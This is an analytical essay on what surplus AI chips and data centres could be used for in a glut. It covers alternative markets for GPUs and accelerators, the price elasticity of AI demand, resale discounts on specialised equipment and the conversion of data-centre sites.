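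AI chips can process a database much faster if it fits in their memory. An H100 reads its own 80 gigabytes of memory at more than 3,000 gigabytes a second but receives data from the rest of the server at about 64, so data that doesn't fit arrives about fifty times more slowly. The 72-chip racks hold over 13 terabytes and have much faster connections to their ordinary processors. Databases are probably the best non-scientific use for these racks, provided the customer's software can run on GPUs.

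Banks estimate the value of complicated contracts by simulating many random price movements and averaging the results. With a million simulations, the average is uncertain by about a thousandth of the spread between outcomes, far more than the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The bank needs 64-bit arithmetic mainly for adding up the totals, so even a B300 could do most of the calculation. But the matrix units, the links between chips and most of the fast memory would go unused. The B200's general-purpose cores can do 75 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while the RTX 5090's can do about 105 trillion at a small fraction of the price. Nvidia's licence terms restrict the use of gaming cards in data centres, which protects AI chips from some of this competition, but a bank can instead buy professional cards that are cheaper than AI chips.

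Cryptocurrency mining is the least promising other use for AI chips. A Bitcoin ASIC does thousands of times as many of the required calculations as any GPU for the same electricity. After Ethereum ended mining in 2022, most gaming cards earned less than 50 cents a day from the coins GPUs could still mine. An H100's memory is about four and a half times as fast as an RTX 3080's. If mining income rose in proportion to memory speed, an H100 would have earned at most $2.25 a day, less than the roughly $3.10 a day its power and cooling cost.

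### Chips with fewer uses than GPUs

Most of these uses depend on the chip being a GPU from Nvidia or AMD. Programmers have spent almost two decades writing scientific software for Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD's GPUs run some of the largest scientific supercomputers. According to figures collected in *SGEMM-cube* (2025), AMD's MI300X has more than twice the double-precision speed of Nvidia's H100. The paper lists no double-precision speed for Intel's Gaudi 3 or Huawei's Ascend 910A.

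Other companies have removed more of what neural networks don't use. These designs also differ in whether a customer can own one.

| Design | How customers usually get it | Programming needed for non-AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Buy or rent | Often little, since many programs already run on them |
| Google's TPU | Rent from Google | Rewrite the calculation as large matrix operations |
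| Amazon's Trainium | Rent from Amazon | Much the same, with Amazon's own tools |
| Groq | Buy racks from Nvidia, or rent | Fit the work into very little on-chip memory |
| Cerebras | Buy a whole system, or rent capacity | Divide the problem among hundreds of thousands of tiny cores |

Cerebras's design has the strongest scientific results of the four narrower designs. The company makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes the latest version, which has 900,000 cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and direct connections only to its four neighbours. This layout resembles the structure of a simulation in which each cell depends on the cells next to it.

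Cerebras chips have an advantage when a scientist wants to solve a problem of fixed size faster. Spreading the problem over more processors leaves each with less to do, until they spend most of their time exchanging data. *Disruptive Changes in Field Equation Modeling* (2022) found that Cerebras cores stayed close to their ideal speed with only 50 cells each, while OpenFOAM, a standard fluid program for ordinary computers, needed over 15,000 cells per processor. At those rates, a simulation with 45 million cells could use all 900,000 Cerebras cores but only about 3,000 ordinary processors. The Cerebras model relied partly on a simulator of the hardware, and the program ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Even 32-bit arithmetic strained the chip's power supply, whose default settings suited the 16-bit arithmetic of AI.

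Molecular dynamics benefits even more. In 2024 researchers from Cerebras and American national laboratories assigned one core to each atom and simulated 800,000 atoms of metal at more than 270,000 steps a second, 179 times as fast as Frontier, then the most powerful supercomputer in the United States, could run the same problem. Frontier can handle far more atoms, but adding processors eventually stops making each step faster. On one gaming card, the Wisevolve program would run about 140 steps a second with that many atoms, though its force calculations are more elaborate.

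These results came from specialists who wrote new programs for unusual hardware. The whole Cerebras chip has only 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as an H100, so many problems don't fit. *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) deals with fluid problems whose cells do not form a regular grid, which add a further difficulty because the programmer has to plan how to spread both the data and the code across the cores. Cerebras also sells much of its capacity to AI customers as a service. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to take 750 megawatts of it through 2028, for over $10 billion.

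Groq's chips are a much less likely choice for science. The company designed them to run language models with very short delays, and its first chip held only 230 megabytes of data, so even a moderately sized simulation would need hundreds of chips. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq-based chips alongside Rubin, and these racks would have few buyers outside AI.

Other users would get access to Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips mainly through the two companies' clouds. Google has recently begun supplying some TPUs to other companies' data centres, but there is no established second-hand market for either chip, and a buyer would depend on Google or Amazon for software. In a glut, a chemist could rent TPUs from Google at a low price, but Google would still own the chips and decide whether to offer them for work other than AI.

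## How much of the capacity other buyers could absorb

Renting surplus chips cheaply to chemists and weather forecasters would help the chips' owners only if those customers had enough money to spend. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is about $430 billion a year at the rate of the quarter to October 2026. That figure includes networking equipment but excludes AMD's chips and those Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it probably understates one year's spending on AI hardware.

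### Other markets against one year of chips

The table shows what share of that $430 billion each alternative market could take if it bought nothing else. The spending figures are round numbers based on market researchers' estimates for 2024 and 2025. The figure for ordinary servers could be off by a third, because researchers disagree about which servers count as AI servers.

| Market | Hardware spending a year | Share of one year's AI chips |
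|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical computing | about $25 billion | 6% |
| Gaming graphics cards | about $20 billion | 5% |
| Graphics for film, design and engineering | about $3 billion | under 1% |
| Ordinary servers, for cloud companies and others | about $150 billion | 35% |

The first three markets together could absorb 11% of the capacity, or 22% if the true figures are twice the estimates. Even 11% is too high, because laboratories also need storage and ordinary processors, and gamers have almost no use for chips that can barely render graphics. Some scientific spending goes to Nvidia's data-centre business and is therefore already counted in the $430 billion.

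Ordinary servers are a much bigger market. Carpinelli and colleagues think that conventional services such as web hosting and databases still bring in most of the large cloud companies' revenue. But these services run on ordinary processors, and few would run better on a GPU. If a tenth of the spending moved to AI chips, mainly for databases, that would be $15 billion, or 3% to 4% of a year's chips.

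Nvidia's past revenue suggests a similar scale. Just before ChatGPT came out, its data-centre revenue was running at about $15 billion a year, less than 4% of the present rate. The $15 billion covered every use of its data-centre chips, including the AI of the time.

If AI chips sold for a quarter of their price, the first three markets could buy 45% of a year's output with the same $48 billion, but the sellers would collect only $48 billion for chips that had cost $192 billion. Buyers would also have to pay for electricity. A full year's output would draw about 15 gigawatts, based on the $29 billion a gigawatt that IREN paid for its equipment, and the power would cost roughly $10 billion a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is two-fifths of what scientists spend on hardware, so scientists could not run all the chips for long even if they got them free.

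*The AI Stranded Asset Problem*, a blog essay, also doubts that simulation, drug discovery, weather modelling and rendering are large enough to absorb every site built for AI, though it gives no market sizes. By the figures above, these markets are far too small.

### Cheaper AI

The only market big enough to fill most of the capacity is AI itself, at lower prices. How much that would help owners depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. For large price changes, the usual formula is

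new use ÷ old use = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

Suppose customers rent 100 chips at $2 an hour each, spending $200 an hour, and the rent halves to $1. If they now rent 150 chips, they spend $150 an hour, a quarter less. If they rent 250, they spend $250 an hour, a quarter more. The elasticity is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. At an elasticity of exactly 1, use doubles and spending stays the same.

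The next table shows how far the rent must fall before customers use all the chips, if owners have installed twice as many as customers want at $1.80 an hour. That was the break-even rent for an H100 in an earlier example.

| Elasticity | Rent at which customers use every chip | Change in customers' total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $0.32 | −65% |
| 0.7 | $0.67 | −26% |
| 1.1 | $0.96 | +7% |
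| 1.5 | $1.13 | +26% |

All the chips stay in use in every row because the rent never falls below the running cost of 30 cents. But an owner who needs $1.80 loses money in every row, even where customers spend more in total. Cheap computing may therefore create enough demand to keep the chips in use without covering their owners' costs.

The first row uses Hausman and Kellogg's estimate of the elasticity for natural gas. Estimates for AI disagree. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports short-run elasticities just above 1, which it calls preliminary. It concludes that there is limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use increases total consumption of it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for the typical model. *State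 of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use, describes demand as inelastic overall, meaning that use responds weakly to price, although some very cheap models attracted so many new tasks that total use rose.

Much of the data in these studies comes from the same source, OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use most companies' models and switch between them by changing one line of code. Its customers are probably more sensitive to price than a bank that has spent months testing one model. *State of AI* points out that the price hardly matters to many businesses, because a few dollars of computing can save an hour of a programmer's time.

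### What the estimates leave out

Zhang and colleagues compared models of similar capability sold at different prices to see how much less customers used the expensive ones. They warn that this probably understates the response to price, because an expensive model may have advantages that their capability measure misses. Sellers' behaviour is another reason to think 0.7 is too low. A seller facing that elasticity could raise its price by 10% and lose only about 6% of its use, taking in more money while serving fewer customers, so it's odd that it hasn't already done so.

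But an estimate for a single model is likely to overstate how much total use would respond to lower prices, because some of a cheaper model's new customers come from its rivals. In a chip glut, the cost of running every model would fall at once, so nobody would gain by switching. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some new models on OpenRouter mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took use from competitors.

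Chip rent is also only part of what the final customer pays. Suppose it makes up half the price of an AI service, and rents halve. If the service passes on the whole saving, its price falls by a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.1, customers use 37% more of the service, and spending on chips falls by 31%. The elasticity of demand for chips with respect to rent is therefore less than 0.5, even though customers respond fairly strongly to the price of the service.

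According to Zhang and colleagues, weekly traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. Over the same period, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year, or roughly 27-fold in all. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the price elasticity of demand would be almost 3. But the growth also came from new customers, better models, and programs that began using enormous numbers of tokens to work through long tasks.

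Falling prices can also make a glut worse. Part of that 71% fall comes from software that gets more work out of the same chip. If software accounted for all of it, customers' use would have to multiply by about three and a half each year just to keep the existing chips busy. The growth needed is lower than that, because new chips and new competitors account for some of the fall. Shale drillers went through something similar when each rig began finding twice as much oil.

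When prices fall, though, customers can buy better models instead of saving the money. The 2026 journal article that followed the first study, also called *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis), found that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. According to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms moved to more capable models as prices fell. The median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Better models usually need more computing for each answer, so upgrading keeps more chips in use than the token count shows.

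Firms also need time to design products around cheap computing, which short-run estimates don't capture, so the response over several years is probably larger than any of these figures. Over one year, which is about as long as a heavily indebted owner can wait, it seems safer to assume that the elasticity for chips is below 1.

### Lost customers and lost lenders

This assumes that customers want as much AI as before at any given price. A glut could begin because customers want less AI, perhaps after it fails to save firms money, or because lenders and investors stop funding it while customers' use keeps growing. Rents would fall in both cases, but the chips would be worth very different amounts a year later.

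Suppose companies rent 100 chips. Income from AI customers pays for 60 of them, and start-ups' investors pay for the other 40. If the investors get scared, the start-ups might keep renting only 10, leaving 30 idle. If paying customers' use then grows 50% a year, they will need 90 chips after one year, and with the start-ups' 10, all 100 will be in use again. Building would have stopped during the slump because the neoclouds couldn't borrow either, and a buyer who took over chips then would do very well.

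Now suppose paying customers lose interest and need only 30 of the 100 chips, and investors cut back to 10. If paying use then recovers by 10% a year, 57 chips are still idle after one year and 54 after two. By then newer chips do the work for less, and most of the idle ones will never earn much again.

In the autumn of 2026, the AI industry's weakness was more in its finances than in demand. Rastogi (2026) reports in *Dead Load* that the main index of American chip shares fell 12.25% on 5 November, its worst day since March 2020, leaving it more than a third below its June peak. Rastogi, a former portfolio manager, accepts that demand for AI is growing and the contracts are real, but worries that the industry's commitments have outrun its cash flow. Brokers' reports of start-ups giving up servers and the fall in long-contract rents that month at least partly fit this explanation.

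The two causes can overlap, because investors' money may be holding prices down. If a lab charges $1 for a service that costs $2 to provide, and its funding ends, it has to double the price or stop selling the service. At an elasticity of 1.1, doubling the price cuts use by more than half. The lost use would have looked like customers' own demand but depended on investors' money.

Governments might also replace some lost customers. *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that states will want generative AI for surveillance and may therefore rescue the industry even if consumers are lukewarm. This is a guess about politics, with no budget to support it. Buying even a tenth of one year's chips at full price would cost $43 billion.

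### What specialised equipment sells for outside its industry

Owners who can't find enough AI customers would have to sell to outsiders. Good evidence of how much they would lose comes from the American aircraft industry, which shrank when defence spending fell after the Cold War. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) followed the equipment of three southern California plants as they were wound down. They recorded the price and buyer of more than 20,000 lots. For 127 of the more valuable lots, all from one plant, they also knew what the plant had paid.

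After allowing for age, the 127 lots sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Discounts were larger for more specialised machines, at 42% for forklifts, 63% for ordinary machine tools and 84% for profilers. A profiler is a machine, often more than 75 feet long, that cuts pieces of wing or fuselage, and few industries outside aerospace need one.

One of the study's examples closely resembles using an AI chip for something other than AI. A company outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds of up to 270 miles an hour and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as bicycle helmet designers. Most of them needed only gentle winds. The tunnel worked well for them, but they wouldn't pay for the speed that had made it expensive. A bank that used a GPU to price contracts would be just as unwilling to pay for its matrix units.

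Aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outside buyers for comparable equipment. They bought about a quarter of the equipment by value, although their industry accounted for less than 1% of American equipment spending. Finding these buyers took time. One plant's owner, which had plenty of cash, spent four months on private sales before holding an auction and sold 32% of its equipment to aerospace firms. Another plant's owner, which was deep in debt, went straight to auction and sold 4.6% to aerospace firms. A lender in a hurry to sell seized chips would be in the second owner's position.

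Prices would fall further here than in the loan example in the section on defaults, where a glut cut the value of year-old chips from 75 to 40. At 28% of 75, the chips would sell for 21, and even the cautious lender would lose almost half of the 40 it was still owed.

Ramey and Shapiro think other industries might do worse than aerospace. An auctioneer they spoke to rated aerospace 10 and steel 2 on a 0-to-10 scale of how easily equipment sells to other sectors. The machines they studied had also hardly been improved upon in years, so little of the discount comes from obsolescence, whereas a surplus AI chip would also lose value because newer chips are better.

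But the whole industry was shrinking. Airlines that sold used aircraft between 1978 and 1991, while air travel was growing, got roughly the full replacement cost after allowing for age. If one neocloud went bankrupt in a strong market, its chips would sell more like those aircraft. The 28 cents is a guide to prices in a general glut, but only a rough one because it comes from a single plant.

### Reusing the site

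None of the three aerospace owners sold a building. Many owners of old factories found that removing asbestos and meeting other environmental rules would cost more than the building would sell for, so they demolished it. An AI data centre is a better prospect for resale because it is new and has a large grid connection, but another user could take over more of some parts than of others.

| Part | Roughly how long it lasts | What ordinary cloud computing could use |
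|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Decades | The building, though it has little floor space for its power |
| Grid connection and substation | 30 years or more | As much of the power as its servers can draw |
| Cooling | 15 to 20 years | The outdoor plant, but ordinary servers need cold air and not liquid |
| Network joining the chips | About five years | Very little |

The network is the largest loss after the chips, and it can cost a quarter as much as the servers. Activant Capital's *Sizing the market for AI compute* (2026) explains that data centres evolved to run many small, unpredictable jobs, which depended much less on communication between machines. An operator of web servers would have no reason to pay for links designed to let thousands of chips work on one model.

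Very dense racks cause a different problem, because ordinary servers in the same hall would use only a fraction of its power. Suppose a hall has 12 megawatts for 100 racks that draw 120 kilowatts each. Ordinary server racks draw about 10 kilowatts, so 100 of them would use 1 megawatt. AI halls leave generous space around the racks, but even if three times as many fitted, three quarters of the power would go unused. The owner would have to put up another building to use the rest. Halls built for H100s, with perhaps 40 kilowatts in a rack, would convert more easily than those for Nvidia's latest systems.

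Location also limits conversion. A signal in optical fibre takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. Users don't notice this delay when a chatbot takes seconds to reply, and it matters even less for training a model. But cloud companies promise customers that a database will survive the loss of a building, so they copy every change to a second site before confirming it. To keep that wait short, they usually place the sites within about 100 kilometres of each other. A campus built beside a gas field, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest other data centre, can't serve as one of these sites. It could still store backups or do work that can wait.

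Friedman, in *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?*, concludes that a hall built for AI chips can't be adapted at all, and that its cooling plant, tax credits and grid upgrades would be stranded if models became much smaller. That goes too far for sites near cities, but it is about right for the network and for a remote campus with no other large electricity user nearby.

### Kedrosky and Nandlall on what would remain

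The investor Paul Kedrosky, a research fellow at MIT, thinks AI would leave far less behind than the telecom boom did. In a July 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he described AI data centres as short-lived and constantly in need of new hardware, unlike railways, which last a century. He made a similar point in December, when he compared a data centre full of GPUs to "a warehouse full of bananas" in an interview with the economist Paul Krugman (Krugman, 2025, *Talking With Paul Kedrosky*).

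Kedrosky argues that chips are 60% to 70% of a data centre's cost, so a company that got the building, power and cooling free would still pay most of the bill. He is replying to the industry's usual argument that these can be reused for the next generation of chips. Counting replacement chips strengthens his case. Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which 65 is for chips that last four years and 35 is for a site that lasts twenty. Over twenty years the owner would spend 325 on chips, so a free site would cut the cost of each year's computing by about a tenth, or a sixth if capital costs 10% a year. With fibre, by contrast, most of the cost was in the trenches and ducts.

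Kedrosky's other argument is weaker. He believes that training models wears chips out, and that a centre with 10,000 to 20,000 chips should expect a failure every three or four hours, or between 11% and 29% of its chips each year. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in Duffy's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, gives an annual failure rate of 9%, the same as Meta's report, and chips usually become obsolete before they break. In March 2026 Kedrosky still called AI one of history's largest capital-spending bubbles, according to Metacast's *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026). His host, the journalist Derek Thompson, had begun to doubt this because revenue and the use of AI agents were growing so fast.

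Vish Nandlall, a telecoms consultant, expects a crash to resemble the fibre bust, in which investors would lose heavily and utilities and infrastructure funds would buy assets cheaply for the next phase of growth (Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*). He had argued in June that recovering the investment now depends on "workload liquidity" (Nandlall (2026), in *The AI infrastructure supercycle*), which presumably means how easily an owner can move capacity to other paying work. The blogger deanofbigdatadobd, in *When Is the Ledger Complete?*, likewise treats the building and its power supply as the scarce and lasting part, and expects most data centres to stay open.

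The Bitcoin miners' sites are the best precedent for this. AI companies paid well for their scarce grid connections, so a site's market value can be far above what it cost to build. But the scarcity comes mostly from demand for AI. Kedrosky describes companies reserving every powered site they can find without knowing what they will need, and others buying land with access to power only to resell it. He says one utility, AEP, was already trying to offload 700 megawatts it had bought for data centres that never came. If demand for AI fell, many of these sites would come up for sale together and face the same fire-sale problem as fibre networks did.

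How far prices then fell would depend on who else wanted the electricity. Unlike a rack of chips, a power station can also serve factories, electric cars and heat pumps, as long as it is near them or the grid can carry the power there. EconoTimes' *ALTÉRRA CEO Cites Broad Power Use in Strategy for AI Bubble Risk* (2026) reports that ALTÉRRA, a climate investment fund, takes its exposure to AI through power assets because electricity has these other uses.

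Nandlall's utilities could gain partly at their customers' expense, because regulators often let a utility charge households for power plants and lines that turn out not to be needed. *The AI Stranded Asset Problem* cites Wisconsin, where customers already owe nearly $1 billion, mostly for power stations that closed early, and the state is debating who would pay for plants built to supply data centres that never open. An infrastructure fund that buys a bankrupt campus at a low price would get the grid connection without having paid for it, while local households might still be paying for the power station built to supply the campus.
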